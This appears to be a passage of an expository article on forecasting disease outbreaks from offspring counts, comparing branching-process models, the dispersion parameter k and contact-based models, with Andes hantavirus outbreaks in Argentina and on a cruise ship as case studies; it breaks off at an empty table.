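# Forecasting an outbreak from early counts of secondary cases when contact tracing is unreliable

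## Secondary cases, offspring distributions and branching processes

Epidemiologists often have to forecast an outbreak before it has enough cases to plot a curve. One method uses the number of people each known patient infected, which investigators can sometimes work out within weeks. A simple probability model, the branching process, uses the distribution of those numbers to estimate the chances that the outbreak dies out by itself, stays small or grows. Researchers have used it for Ebola, for COVID-19 and, in 2026, for Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass from person to person. The method needs little data, but it depends on investigators correctly identifying who infected whom.

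Suppose investigators have followed ten patients until none of them is infectious any longer, and that the ten infected 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 people. A person whom a given patient infected directly is a *secondary case* of that patient, and the number of secondary cases that one patient causes is the patient's *offspring count*. Ten patients caused ten secondary cases, so the mean is 1. Yet only one of the ten infected exactly one person. Seven infected nobody, and a single patient caused seven of the ten secondary cases. (It matters that the ten are no longer infectious. A patient who still is may infect more people, and the count so far is then only a minimum.)

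The *offspring distribution* gives the probability that a patient causes 0, 1, 2 and so on secondary cases. Among these ten patients, 70% caused none, and 10% each caused one, two and seven. Forecasters normally fit a smooth distribution to such counts, because the sample is small and using the raw percentages as probabilities would implausibly make seven secondary cases possible but six impossible.

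The mean of the offspring distribution is the *reproduction number*, R. Its value in a fully susceptible population, before anyone takes control measures, is the *basic reproduction number*, R0. Vaccination, earlier infections, isolation of patients and caution usually pull R below R0, so investigators in the middle of an outbreak mostly observe R. If R is 1 or less, every chain of infection eventually ends, but if R is above 1, a chain may keep growing.

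Ten patients who infected one person each would also have an R of 1, but their outbreak would behave quite differently. Forecasters therefore also need the *dispersion parameter* k, which measures how evenly secondary cases are distributed among patients. A small k means that a few patients cause most of the cases.

### Contacts and attack rates

Much outbreak data instead consists of rates among exposed people. A *contact* is a person whose exposure to a patient meets a stated definition, such as sharing a home. The *attack rate* is the share of an exposed population that becomes infected, whoever the source was. If 12 of 80 wedding guests catch the infection, the attack rate is 15%. The *secondary attack rate* is the share of a patient's listed contacts whom that patient infected.

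For the patient with seven secondary cases, the secondary attack rate would be 70% if investigators had listed ten contacts and 5% if they had listed 140. The offspring count is seven either way because it has no denominator. It does not depend on how anyone defines a contact, though it does depend on finding all seven people and linking them to the right patient. Multiplying a patient's contacts by the secondary attack rate gives the offspring count only if everyone that patient infected was on the list. Reviewers keep the two kinds of evidence apart for this reason. In *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*, McKee, Yu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 491 papers on the virus that causes COVID-19 and examined both attack rates at events and the transmission patterns of individual patients.

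### The branching process

An outbreak can be drawn as a family tree, with the first patient at the top, that patient's secondary cases as children, and their secondary cases as grandchildren. All the cases that descend from one introduction of the infection form a *transmission chain*. A branching process generates such trees at random. It draws the first case's number of secondary cases from the offspring distribution, then does the same for each of those cases, generation after generation, until a generation has no cases. Mathematicians call it the Bienaymé–Galton–Watson process. Francis Galton and Henry Watson used it in the 1870s to study how surnames die out.

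We can use the ten patients' counts to simulate a crude branching process. We write each count on a slip of paper, put the slips in a hat, and draw one for each new case, returning it each time. In 70% of runs the first draw is a zero and the chain ends. In 10% of runs the first patient infects seven people, and the chain then stops at the next step only if all seven draw a zero, which has a probability of 0.7^7, or about 8%. The average count on the slips is the same in every run, but the outcome depends almost entirely on the first few draws.

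The model makes two assumptions that will be harder to defend in later sections. The first is that each case draws its number of secondary cases independently from the same distribution, so people don't change their behaviour in response to earlier cases. The second, as Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz (2006) point out in *Moving beyond averages*, is that the supply of susceptible people never runs short. This second assumption is reasonable for the first weeks of an outbreak in a city, but less so in a household or on a ship.

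### Three offspring distributions

Offspring counts differ partly because patients differ in how infectious they are. Infectiousness here broadly includes how long patients shed virus and how much, how many people they meet, how soon they reach a hospital and whether the hospital protects its staff. Counts also differ by chance, so two patients in identical circumstances can still infect different numbers of people.

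Lloyd-Smith and colleagues separate circumstances from luck by giving each patient an expected number of secondary cases, the patient's own reproduction number, which depends on the circumstances of that infection. The actual count varies by chance around this number, following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events that occur at a known average rate. The three usual offspring distributions correspond to three assumptions about how the expected number varies from patient to patient.

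If every patient has the same expected number of secondary cases, the counts follow a *Poisson* distribution with mean R, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is also R. This would be the case if all patients were infectious for the same time and transmitted at the same rate.

If all patients transmit at the same rate but their infectious periods follow an exponential distribution, with many short periods and a few long ones, the counts of secondary cases follow a *geometric* distribution with variance R + R². Many standard epidemic models implicitly assume exponential infectious periods, because patients in them recover at a constant rate however long they have been ill.

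If the expected number varies for any mixture of reasons, a flexible choice is to let it follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers that can be narrow and humped or heavily skewed. With mean R and shape k, the gamma distribution has variance R²/k. The counts then follow a *negative binomial* distribution, whose variance is the sum of the part due to luck and the part due to differences between patients:

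variance = R + R²/k

The probability that a patient infects nobody is (1 + R/k)^(−k). For j secondary cases it is

P(j) = Γ(k + j) / (j! Γ(k)) × (k/(k + R))^k × (R/(k + R))^j

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Setting k = 1 gives the geometric distribution. As k grows without limit, the second term of the variance vanishes and the Poisson returns.

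The choice of offspring distribution matters for the ten patients. Their counts have a variance of 4.4, close to the 4.3 of a negative binomial with R = 1 and k = 0.3.

| Offspring distribution, R = 1 | Variance | Expected number of ten patients who infect nobody | Chance that at least one of ten infects seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1 | 3.7 | 0.08% |
| Geometric | 2 | 5.0 | 7.5% |
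| Negative binomial, k = 0.3 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 27% |

Seven of the ten patients infected nobody and one infected seven people. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of the second result is close to one in a thousand. The comparison makes the negative binomial look somewhat better than it should, because its k was estimated from the same ten counts, but correcting for this would not make the Poisson plausible.

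### Superspreading and the emergence of disease

The negative binomial became the usual choice after Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005) published *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*. The 2003 epidemic of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) prompted the work. A few patients infected very large numbers of people, and they shared no obvious trait that doctors could have used to identify them beforehand.

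The team assembled twelve datasets on eight infections that spread directly between people. Some came from single outbreaks in which investigators had traced each patient's secondary cases, and others from surveillance records of repeated introductions. The team fitted the three distributions and compared them by the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. A model's Akaike weight is roughly the probability that it is the best of the three. The 2006 chapter gives these representative results, all from before specific control measures began.

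| Disease and data | Cases | R | k (90% interval) | Best-supported distribution (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Singapore 2003 | 57 | 1.63 | 0.16 (0.11–0.64) | Negative binomial (1.00) |
| Measles, United States 1997–1999 | 165 | 0.63 | 0.23 (0.16–0.39) | Data too coarse to compare |
| Smallpox (variola major), Europe 1958–1973 | 32 | 3.19 | 0.37 (0.26–0.69) | Negative binomial (0.98) |
| Monkeypox, Zaire 1980–1984 | 147 | 0.32 | 0.58 (0.32–3.57) | Geometric (0.62) |
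| Smallpox (variola minor), England 1966 | 25 | 1.60 | 0.65 (0.34–2.32) | Geometric (0.71) |
| Pneumonic plague, six outbreaks | 74 | 1.32 | 1.37 (0.88–3.53) | Geometric (0.67) |

The Poisson distribution performed much worse than the alternatives in all five formal comparisons. The negative binomial was clearly best in only two. In the other three, the simpler geometric distribution ranked first, and the negative binomial had a weight of about a third. The evidence against equal transmission is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a small k in any one disease, and several of the intervals are wide enough to include fairly even transmission. Ebola transmission appeared more even still, though the researchers distrusted the source data, and a hantavirus outbreak with person-to-person spread was intermediate.

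They also proposed a definition of superspreading. Researchers had previously published at least four arbitrary thresholds for SARS alone. Under the proposed definition, a superspreader is any patient who infects more people than the 99th percentile of a Poisson distribution whose mean is the disease's R in that setting. For R = 1 the threshold is more than four secondary cases, so the patient who infected seven qualifies. The observed share of superspreaders fell outside the range predicted by the Poisson distribution in five of eight datasets, and within the range predicted by the negative binomial in all eight.

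The paper's best-known result is that uneven transmission makes a new outbreak less likely to take hold. The team simulated 10,000 outbreaks for each of several values of k, each starting from a single case with an R0 of 1.5. The share of outbreaks that reached 100 cases was 58% with a Poisson distribution, 33% with k = 1, 24% with k = 0.5 and 7% with k = 0.1. When transmission is uneven, most introductions die out because most patients infect nobody. The outbreaks that survive grow faster because they include a patient who infected many people. The researchers saw this pattern in SARS, which caused explosive epidemics in a few cities but did not spread lastingly in many other places that received cases.

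Completely isolating a random half of patients halves R, as does halving every patient's infectiousness. Isolation stops more outbreaks because it leaves more patients who infect nobody.

### Later estimates

*Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (Endo and colleagues, 2020) put k for COVID-19 at about 0.1, which would mean that about 10% of patients caused 80% of transmission. *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* (Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall, 2023) reviewed 28 studies and found k below 1 in 26 of them. The estimates ranged from 0.04 to 2.97, with a pooled value of 0.41. The pooled value deserves little weight because the studies disagreed far more than sampling error could explain. Part of the disagreement reflects real differences between settings. In Hunan, for example, k was 0.72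 for transmission to household contacts and 0.14 for community contacts.

In 2006 Lloyd-Smith and colleagues noticed that estimates of k from separate outbreaks of the same disease tended to be similar, and suggested that k might be a property of the disease. Later evidence supports this only weakly. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* (2023) covers 16 datasets, and among the three pathogens with more than one dataset, only the SARS virus gave reasonably consistent values. Behaviour also affects k. According to *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (2026), average daily contacts in the United Kingdom fell from 11.5 to 4.7 during 2020. R fell too, but transmission became more uneven because many people stayed at home while essential workers could not. An estimate of k from one outbreak is therefore a rough guide to the next, even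 for the same virus.

Some of the 2005 values have shifted. For mpox (formerly monkeypox), *Viral introductions and return to baseline sexual behaviors maintain low-level mpox incidence* (2026) cites k values of around 0.36, below the 2005 estimate of 0.58 and just inside its interval, which starts at 0.32. The Ebola estimate has moved further. In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, Taube, Miller and Drake (2022) gathered 382 published trees of who infected whom and found a median k below 1 for Ebola, as well as for measles, SARS, MERS, influenza and COVID-19. They first assumed that patients with no recorded secondary cases had infected nobody, which gave a median k of 0.06 for SARS. When they instead assumed that all of these patients had infected someone unrecorded, and left them out, the SARS median rose to 0.87 and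 Ebola transmission no longer looked uneven. The true value lies somewhere between these extremes, and the estimate depends heavily on how many of the recorded zeros are real.

The most uneven recent estimate is for Nipah virus, which reaches people from fruit bats. Kim, Mogasale and colleagues (2026), in *Transmission dynamics of Nipah virus in Bangladesh and India, 2001–2026*, estimated an R of 0.43 and a k of 0.04 from 323 cases in 67 outbreaks, 40 of which had only one patient. There is broad agreement that uneven transmission is normal; Didelot, Helekal and Roberts (2025), in *Ancestral process for infectious disease outbreaks with superspreading*, call it "the rule rather than the exception". There is less agreement that the negative binomial is always the right distribution for it. Kremer and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*,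 tried other distributions for the transmission rate and advised caution, because a wrong choice can distort the estimated mean and variance when transmission is very uneven.

### What a forecaster wants to know

Given an offspring distribution, a forecaster can use a branching process to estimate the *extinction probability*, which is the chance that a chain of transmission ends by itself. The process also gives a range of possible outbreak sizes, often with many tiny outbreaks and a few big ones. Because it tracks generations rather than days, predicting when cases will occur also requires the *generation interval*, the time between the infection of a patient and the infection of that patient's secondary case. Researchers often substitute the serial interval, the time between the two people's first symptoms, because it is easier to observe.

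In *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)*, Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 outbreaks, each starting from one infectious person, with no countermeasures. They used an R0 of 2.12, a k of 0.316 and a mean serial interval of about 23 days, all taken from an outbreak in Argentina in 2018–2019. After four months, about three-quarters of the simulated outbreaks had fewer than 50 cases, and the chance that an outbreak had already died out was over 70%. A forecaster who knew only the R0 would have expected steady growth.

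## What each kind of model needs, and which data arrive first

The Andes virus simulations used an R0 and a k from an outbreak in Argentina. A forecaster who has no such estimates, or doubts that they apply, can start from the attack rate in an exposed group or from a contact model, which multiplies a patient's number of contacts by the probability of infecting each one. All of these approaches begin with the same infections, but they use different denominators, take different lengths of time to complete and depend on different people's records. Much of that time is the *incubation period*, the time from infection to first symptoms.

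| Input | Numerator | Denominator | Follow-up | Who collects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring count | People whom one patient infected directly | None for one patient; the number of patients for the mean | Until the patient is no longer infectious, plus the longest incubation period | Investigators who decide who infected each case |
| Attack rate | Everyone in a group who caught the infection, from any source | Everyone in the group at the start | Until transmission in the group has ended, plus the longest incubation period | Whoever holds the list of members, such as a ship's operator, and the clinics and laboratories that find cases |
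| Secondary attack rate | Listed contacts whom the patient infected | All listed contacts | The longest incubation period after each contact's last exposure | Contact tracers, who must also follow the contacts who stay well |
| Contact model | Contacts, for the first factor; infected contacts, for the second | Patients or survey respondents, for the first factor; listed contacts, for the second | None for a survey that predates the outbreak; as for the secondary attack rate for the probability | Survey teams and contact tracers |

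The secondary attack rate is laborious to measure because teams must also follow contacts who stay well. Early in 2020, French health teams interviewed each confirmed COVID-19 patient about everyone they had met since the day before their symptoms began. People who lived with the patient, or had spent more than 15 minutes face to face with them within a metre, counted as moderate- or high-risk contacts. Regional teams telephoned these contacts every day for 14 days but tested only those who developed symptoms. The teams did not list people who had passed a patient briefly in a shop. *Early chains of transmission of COVID-19 in France, January to March 2020* (Paireau, Mailles and colleagues, 2022) reports that the epidemic soon overwhelmed this system. The database holds the contacts of 31% of cases from the beginning of the epidemic, 2% from the last two weeks, and only 1% in the two worst-affected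 regions.

Other countries defined a contact differently. *Risk factors for COVID-19 transmission in England* defines a contact as anyone the patient named as a close contact from two days before symptoms began.

### Three infections, two attack rates

Suppose a patient infects three people. The secondary attack rate is 10% if tracers list 30 contacts, but 1% if they use a looser definition of contact and list 300. Multiplying either rate by its own number of contacts correctly gives three secondary cases. But a forecaster who takes the 10% from one report and the 300 contacts from another will predict 30, ten times too many.

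This mistake is easy to make because two authorities can define contacts differently in the same outbreak. After Andes virus spread on the cruise ship MV Hondius in April 2026, *Rapid scientific advice on the management of passengers* (2026), from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), classed everyone on board as a high-risk contact for disembarkation. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) gave narrower examples, such as cabin mates, intimate partners and people with prolonged close exposure indoors. By July, 317 high-risk and 336 low-risk contacts worldwide had completed monitoring. Adding the low-risk contacts to the denominator would roughly halve any attack rate calculated for the high-risk group.

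The arithmetic behind the example is an identity:

mean offspring count = mean number of contacts per patient × secondary attack rate

*Cellular Superspreaders*, a paper on HIV inside the body, gives the same relation as an approximation for R0. In the French data, the 735 traced patients had an average of 8.3 listed contacts each, and 4.1% of the contacts became cases. The product is 0.34, which is also what Paireau and colleagues found by counting secondary cases per patient. The two values must agree because the number of contacts cancels in the multiplication.

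The mean number of secondary cases equals the mean number of contacts times the attack rate only if the attack rate pools all the contacts. Suppose one patient infects 3 of 30 contacts and another infects 1 of 2. They average 2 secondary cases and 16 contacts each. The pooled attack rate is 4 in 32, or 12.5%, and 12.5% of 16 is 2. Averaging the two patients' own rates, 10% and 50%, gives 30%, which would imply 4.8 secondary cases per patient.

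Multiplying contacts per case by attack risk also misses infections outside the contact list. *Serosurvey on Household Contacts of Marburg Hemorrhagic Fever Patients*, on a virus related to Ebola virus, estimated a reproduction number of 0.93 by multiplying 4.46 household contacts per patient by an attack risk of 21%. That estimate covers only transmission within households. The attack risk comes from 53 contacts, of whom 11 fell ill, and excludes 98 others whom the investigators had too little information to classify.

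The product is enough for a forecast in the same setting, where the next patients live in the same town, meet people at the same rate and face the same control measures. A branching process does not use the number of people whom a patient met without infecting, so it makes no difference whether the three secondary cases came from 30 contacts or 300.

### Which figures settle first

Suppose that the three people fall ill one, three and five weeks after their exposure. That is plausible for Andes virus, whose symptoms usually begin one to six weeks after exposure and sometimes as late as eight. With 30 contacts, the secondary attack rate is 3.3% after one week, 6.7% after three and 10% after five. Even that last figure may not be final, because one of the other 27 may still fall ill. WHO advised monitoring high-risk contacts for 42 days, which covers the usual range but ends two weeks before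 the latest onsets.

For a single patient, the offspring count rises on the same days as the attack rate, so it is final no sooner. When there are several patients, each patient's count becomes final separately, so the earliest patients' counts may be complete while the outbreak is still going on. The attack rate of the whole group is final only after the last chain of transmission has ended.

WHO knew of eight cases linked to the Hondius on 8 May 2026 and 13 by 27 May. With the same denominator, an attack rate calculated on the first date would have been about 60% of the later one. The count rose partly because health services were monitoring contacts. Of the last three cases, one developed symptoms under monitoring, and health services found the other two through weekly tests of high-risk contacts. No further cases appeared, but nobody could be sure of that until follow-up ended. On 2 July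 WHO reported that every contact had completed the 42 days of follow-up.

Forecasters can sometimes estimate the final number of cases early. If half of all incubation periods are shorter than ten days, and six people have fallen ill within ten days of a shared exposure, about twelve will eventually fall ill. *Estimating the Epidemic Size of Superspreading Coronavirus Outbreaks in Real Time* uses a version of this method, called back-calculation. It works only if everyone caught the infection at about the same time and the distribution of incubation periods is known. Infections at a dinner may meet the first condition, but those on a voyage with several generations of cases do not.

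Authorities also fix cut-offs for administrative reasons, so two rates for the same households can differ. *Household transmission dynamics of COVID-19 among residents of Delhi, India* defines one rate by positive tests within 28 days and another by positive tests within 14, because the district's tracers followed contacts for 14 days. The first rate also divides by all enrolled contacts, and the second only by those who took a test. *Assessing secondary attack rates among household contacts*, on the 2009 influenza pandemic in Ontario, excludes contacts who could not be followed up and secondary cases whose symptoms began more than 14 days after the first patient's. Even with legal powers to investigate, the investigators thought their rates probably included people the first patient had not infected directly.

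Estimating a secondary attack rate requires working out who infected whom, and estimating an overall attack rate does not, although this advantage is often said to apply to attack rates in general. *Estimating and interpreting secondary attack risk* (Sharker and Kenah, 2021) objects that the usual statistical models attribute every later infection in a household to its first patient. If a mother infects her son and he infects his sister, those models record two infections by the mother, which biases the estimate of her chance of infecting each child.

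Offspring counts always have this problem, because each infection must be assigned to one patient. The English tracing system linked a new case to a patient only if their contact took place between 2 and 14 days before the new case's symptoms or test. If several patients qualified, a further rule picked one. If no link could be made, the analysts assumed that no transmission had occurred.

Offspring counts also underestimate transmission because recent patients have not yet had time to infect others, and this bias is worst when an outbreak is growing. Suppose every patient infects exactly two people, and the outbreak has reached its fourth generation, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 cases. The 15 patients have caused 14 secondary cases, so the mean is 0.93 and the outbreak appears to be dying out. Excluding the eight most recent patients gives 14 divided by 7, which is the correct value of 2. A later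 section explains how forecasters can correct for recent patients without discarding them. The French data may have a similar bias. Infector and secondary case fell ill 5.1 days apart on average in pairs that came from contact tracing, and 6.8 days apart in pairs that investigators reconstructed afterwards, probably because the tracers missed some late transmissions.

*Beyond R0* (Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues, 2020) lists two sources of offspring distributions, besides contact tracing, that can be available during an outbreak. Virus genomes can show which cases are closely related, though countries and laboratories are often slow to share them. Analysts can also simulate outbreaks with many combinations of R0 and k, and keep the combinations whose simulated outbreaks resemble the early case numbers.

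The earliest data are the numbers of contacts, because researchers can collect them before an outbreak begins. France had surveyed its population's contacts in 2012, and the age pattern among the contacts traced in 2020 closely resembled the survey's (a correlation of 0.80). A survey cannot measure the probability of infection per contact, so for a new disease that estimate has to wait for contact-tracing data.

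### Can the counts separate contacts from infectiousness?

If contacts and probability both matter, it would be useful to estimate them separately from the offspring counts. Two groups have tried.

Okolie, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-type branching inference on contact trees with application to COVID-19*, simulated outbreaks in which every patient had four contacts and R0 was 6. They then analysed 753 of the resulting transmission trees as if they did not know the number of contacts. When they assumed four contacts, they estimated an R0 of 6.04 and a transmission rate of 1.51 per contact. When they assumed twelve, the estimated R0 fell by about a fifth, to 4.77, and the estimated rate per contact fell by almost three-quarters, to 0.40. R0 here is the number of contacts multiplied by the rate per contact, and the trees give a fairly good estimate of that product but much poorer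 estimates of the two factors.

Transmission times contain some information about the number of contacts. A patient with only four contacts infects others more slowly after each infection because fewer contacts remain, while a patient with twelve hardly slows at all. With the exact time of every transmission, the method easily determined that there were four contacts. When the researchers hid all the transmission times, the estimated number of contacts rose to 6.6 on average and became very uncertain, but the interval for R0, 4.0 to 6.7, still included the true value. Investigators in a real outbreak rarely know when each transmission happened, and a list of offspring counts contains no times.

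The method gave an R0 of 2.60 (95% interval 1.08 to 5.25) for COVID-19 patients in Karnataka, India. Its estimate of the mean number of contacts had a most probable value of 10 and an average of 17.5. An earlier paper, *Contact tracing of COVID-19 in Karnataka, India*, fitted only a negative binomial to offspring counts from the same state and obtained an R of 2.04 (interval 1.56 to 2.67) for patients with symptoms. The two analyses used different groups of patients, so the interval widths are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the more detailed model improved the estimate of R.

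Hilton and Hall (2024), in *A beta-Poisson model for infectious disease transmission*, take a different route. Where the negative binomial has a single expected number for each patient, their model has two steps. Each patient has a random number of contacts, which follows a Poisson distribution with the same mean N for everyone. Each patient also has a personal probability p of infecting any one contact, which follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average of p is R/N, so the mean offspring count is N × R/N, or R. In terms of R and k, the variance is

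variance = R + R²(N − R) / (kN + R)

As N grows while R stays fixed, the second term approaches R²/k and the model becomes the negative binomial. The negative binomial therefore describes patients with unlimited contacts and a tiny chance of infecting each one.

For the ten patients in the previous section, with R = 1 and k = 0.3, the models converge quickly as the number of contacts per patient grows. The variance in secondary cases is 3.25 with 10 contacts per patient, 4.19 with 100, and 4.33 with unlimited contacts. Telling 4.19 from 4.33 would take far more patients than early outbreaks provide.

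Hilton and Hall fitted both models, and simpler ones, to eight sets of offspring counts. They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where a lower score is better and each extra parameter adds two points to the score.

| Outbreak | Patients | Mean offspring count | AIC, geometric | AIC, negative binomial | AIC, beta-Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonic plague, several outbreaks | 40 | 1.32 | **129.1** | 130.6 | 132.2 |
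| Mpox, Zaire | 208 | 0.30 | **295.9** | 296.6 | 298.6 |
| Ebola, Nigeria 2014 | 20 | 0.95 | 56.0 | **47.5** | 49.4 |
| Ebola, Guinea 2014 | 152 | 0.95 | 413.6 | **358.4** | 360.4 |
| SARS, Singapore 2003 | 201 | 0.79 | 496.2 | **357.5** | 359.5 |
| MERS, South Korea 2015 | 166 | 1.05 | 473.2 | **224.7** | 226.7 |
| MERS, Saudi Arabia 2015 | 24 | 0.96 | **67.1** | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Norovirus, Netherlands 2012 | 46 | 0.93 | **125.3** | 126.6 | 128.5 |

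The beta-Poisson model does not have the best score for any of the eight outbreaks. For mpox, SARS and both MERS outbreaks, the best-fitting beta-Poisson is identical to the negative binomial, so its score is worse by exactly the two-point penalty for its extra parameter. It fits the other four outbreaks slightly better, but even for plague, where the gain is largest, the better fit improves the score by less than half a point, too little to offset the penalty. The best estimate for plague is about four contacts per patient, with a 95% interval from two to infinity. The intervals for the other seven outbreaks also include infinity.

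The counts were therefore not enough to distinguish the two models, but this limit of the data does not show that the number of contacts is unimportant. The model also assumes that patients differ only in infectiousness, while their contacts all follow the same distribution, so it cannot represent a patient who infected many people because they met many people. Hilton and Hall doubt that adding variation in contacts would help, since the data are already barely enough to support the model they have. They recommend the negative binomial for describing outbreaks and predicting uncontrolled spread, and think their own model could be useful for predicting the effect of measures that reduce contacts.

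### What contact models can do that offspring counts cannot

A patient who infected seven people might have met 70 and infected 10% of them, or met 10 and infected 70%. If a government limits everyone to 10 contacts, the first patient would infect one person on average and the second would still infect seven. Masks and faster isolation might help in both cases. A forecaster who has only the offspring distribution can lower R by an assumed amount, but can't work out what that amount should be or how k should change.

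*Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) adds a reason why the distinction matters later in an epidemic. People with many contacts are likely to catch an infection early as well as to pass it on, so many of them are immune by the time it is widespread. People who would shed unusually large amounts of virus are not especially likely to catch it early, so they can still become superspreaders later.

Tracers can also use contact data to decide whom to quarantine and, if they can follow only some of a patient's contacts, whom to follow first. In France, 7.9% of family contacts became cases, compared with 3.4% of co-workers and friends and 1.1% of hospital contacts. After adjusting for age, the odds of infection for family members were about twice those for co-workers and friends. These comparisons require a record of the contacts who stayed well, and offspring counts include only those who became infected.

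Uninfected contacts can help with the forecast too. A patient who infects nobody has an offspring count of zero, whether they exposed three people or thirty. If each contact had a 10% chance of infection, all three would escape 73% of the time, so a zero from three contacts is weak evidence of a lower risk. All thirty would escape only 4% of the time, so a zero from thirty contacts is fair evidence that the true risk is below 10%.

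Contact models also have an advantage in small groups, where susceptible people soon run out. A negative binomial model can simulate a patient in a family of four infecting nine relatives. A contact model limits infections to the people the patient can meet, and the infection rate falls as fewer of them remain susceptible.

The most important argument for a contact model is that it can be adapted to new settings. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues stress that R0 and the distribution of secondary cases depend on the pathogen, the population and the circumstances together. An offspring distribution measured in one town in one month reflects that town's households, hospitals and habits, and a forecaster can't separate their effects afterwards. A contact model represents them separately. A review of COVID-19 studies, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) Setting-specific Transmission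 Rates*, estimated the average household secondary attack rate at 21.1%. At that rate, a patient who lives with two other people infects 0.4 of them on average, and one who lives with six infects 1.3. If transmission happened only at home and every household were like the patient's, the first outbreak would die out and the second could grow. A forecaster who applied offspring counts from the small households to the large ones would miss that possible growth.

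The review's studies defined households in broadly the same way, yet their attack rates ranged from 6.1% to 51.2%. The number of secondary cases per patient varied even more, from 0.05 to 5.5. One study had the lowest value on both measures and another had the highest. Dividing secondary cases per patient by the attack rate implies fewer than one household contact per patient in the first study and about eleven in the second. Household size therefore explains a good part of the difference in secondary cases, as a contact model would predict. But the probability of infection per contact still differs eightfold, so a forecaster cannot simply apply either measure from one study to a new outbreak.

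Hilton and Hall make the same point about their own parameters. Children shed more influenza virus than adults and more of their contacts involve touch, so a transmission probability estimated from adults will be wrong for a school. Four of their eight datasets include transmission in hospitals, where patients are unusually ill and the people around them are mostly staff. With a contact model, the forecaster at least has to state which of these things will change in the new place, and by how much. The model also needs a list of contacts that includes the exposures through which the infection spreads, and early in an outbreak tracers may not know which those are.

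## Why it is hard to tell which contacts cause infection

A contact list records who was near a patient. A contact model also requires data on which of those encounters would have passed on the infection, which investigators can't observe because nobody notices the moment of infection. When a woman falls ill three weeks after sitting beside a sick man at dinner, investigators infer that he infected her, but she could have caught the infection from her husband, who was at the same dinner, or from mice in her shed.

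Even if the man did infect her, investigators may not know whether the cause was a handshake, a conversation or the air in the room. His offspring count rises by one regardless, but the uncertainty matters for a contact model because the modeller has to decide which kind of contact to count.

Experts still disagree about which contacts spread Andes virus, even though its outbreaks are small enough for investigators to interview almost everyone. People usually catch the virus from rodents and only sometimes from each other, and symptoms take weeks to appear, so it is hard to trace an infection to a particular contact.

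### The Epuyén outbreak

The best-documented outbreak was in Epuyén, a village in Chubut Province, Argentina, between November 2018 and February 2019. *"Super-Spreaders" and Person-to-Person Transmission of Andes Virus in Argentina* (Martínez, Di Paola and colleagues, 2020) reported 34 cases and 11 deaths. The researchers reconstructed the transmission chain from interviews with patients and their contacts.

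The first patient was a 68-year-old man who had probably caught Andes hantavirus from rodents near his home. On 3 November, the day his fever began, he spent 90 minutes at a birthday party with about 100 guests. Five of them fell ill 17 to 24 days later. According to Goodman's *What doctors know about how the Andes hantavirus spreads*, two had sat about a foot from him at the same table, two had sat about four feet away at neighbouring tables, and the fifth had only crossed paths with him briefly on the way to the restroom.

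One of the five, a 61-year-old man with an active social life, infected six people, including his wife, before he died. She had a fever when she attended his wake, and ten people caught the virus there. These three patients account for 21 of the 33 secondary cases, or 64%.

Around the end of December, the authorities isolated patients, told high-risk contacts to stay at home for at least 40 days and banned large gatherings. Martínez and colleagues estimated that R was 2.12 before these measures and 0.96 afterwards.

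### Who infected whom

Four of the 34 patients in the reconstruction had been in contact with more than one possible infector, as the blog Deplatform Disease notes in *People are panicking over how hantavirus spreads*. Summaries can easily omit this uncertainty. *Person-person spread of hantavirus*, a summary of the paper by the European Society for Clinical Virology (ESCV), assigns two of those four patients to a single infector.

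The dates when symptoms began often can't show which contact caused an infection. Guo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and Superspreading Potential of Andes Virus Person-to-Person Transmission*, collected 76 pairs of infector and infected person from outbreaks in Argentina. The second person's symptoms began 22 days after the first's on average, with a standard deviation of 7 days. A gap of about 8 to 36 days is therefore unremarkable, and in the middle of an outbreak several patients may have fallen ill that long before a new patient did.

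Investigators need to know how risky each contact was to judge which one probably caused an infection, but that risk is what they are trying to estimate. Suppose a woman fell ill after visiting two sick neighbours, and the first visit carried a 30% chance of infection and the second 10%. The first neighbour would be roughly three times as likely to be the source. Investigators who don't know these percentages and treat the neighbours as equally likely sources will underestimate the difference in risk between the two kinds of visit.

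A patient may also have caught the virus from a rodent rather than from another patient. Toledo, Haby and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for Human-to-Human Transmission of Hantavirus*, objected that nobody seemed to have checked whether the Epuyén patients, most of whom lived in the same town, had also been exposed to infected rodents. Investigators can easily miss a rodent source at first, as they did when Sin Nombre virus, a North American hantavirus, infected visitors to Yosemite.

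Toledo and colleagues went further and concluded that the "balance of the evidence" did not support transmission of Andes virus between people. They gave most weight to studies with a comparison group, such as one in a Chilean hospital where 4.3% of 140 staff exposed to patients had antibodies, against 3.4% of 179 unexposed staff. But antibodies persist for years, so a survey like this mostly detects old infections, and a few recent ones would hardly change the percentages. The general conclusion now looks wrong, especially after the 2026 outbreak among people who had travelled on one ship. The objection to individual links is harder to dismiss, because if one or two of the 33 secondary cases in Epuyén came from rodents, the interviews would not reveal it.

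Ferrés, Vial and colleagues (2007), in *Prospective Evaluation of Household Contacts of Persons with Hantavirus Cardiopulmonary Syndrome*, enrolled 76 patients in Chile between 2001 and 2005, along with 476 people who had recently slept in the same houses. They took blood from these contacts at least weekly for four weeks, and asked each one about contact with the patient and about possible exposure to rodents through activities such as cleaning barns. Sixteen contacts (3.4%) developed the disease.

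| Evidence on the source of infection | Contacts who fell ill |
|---|---|
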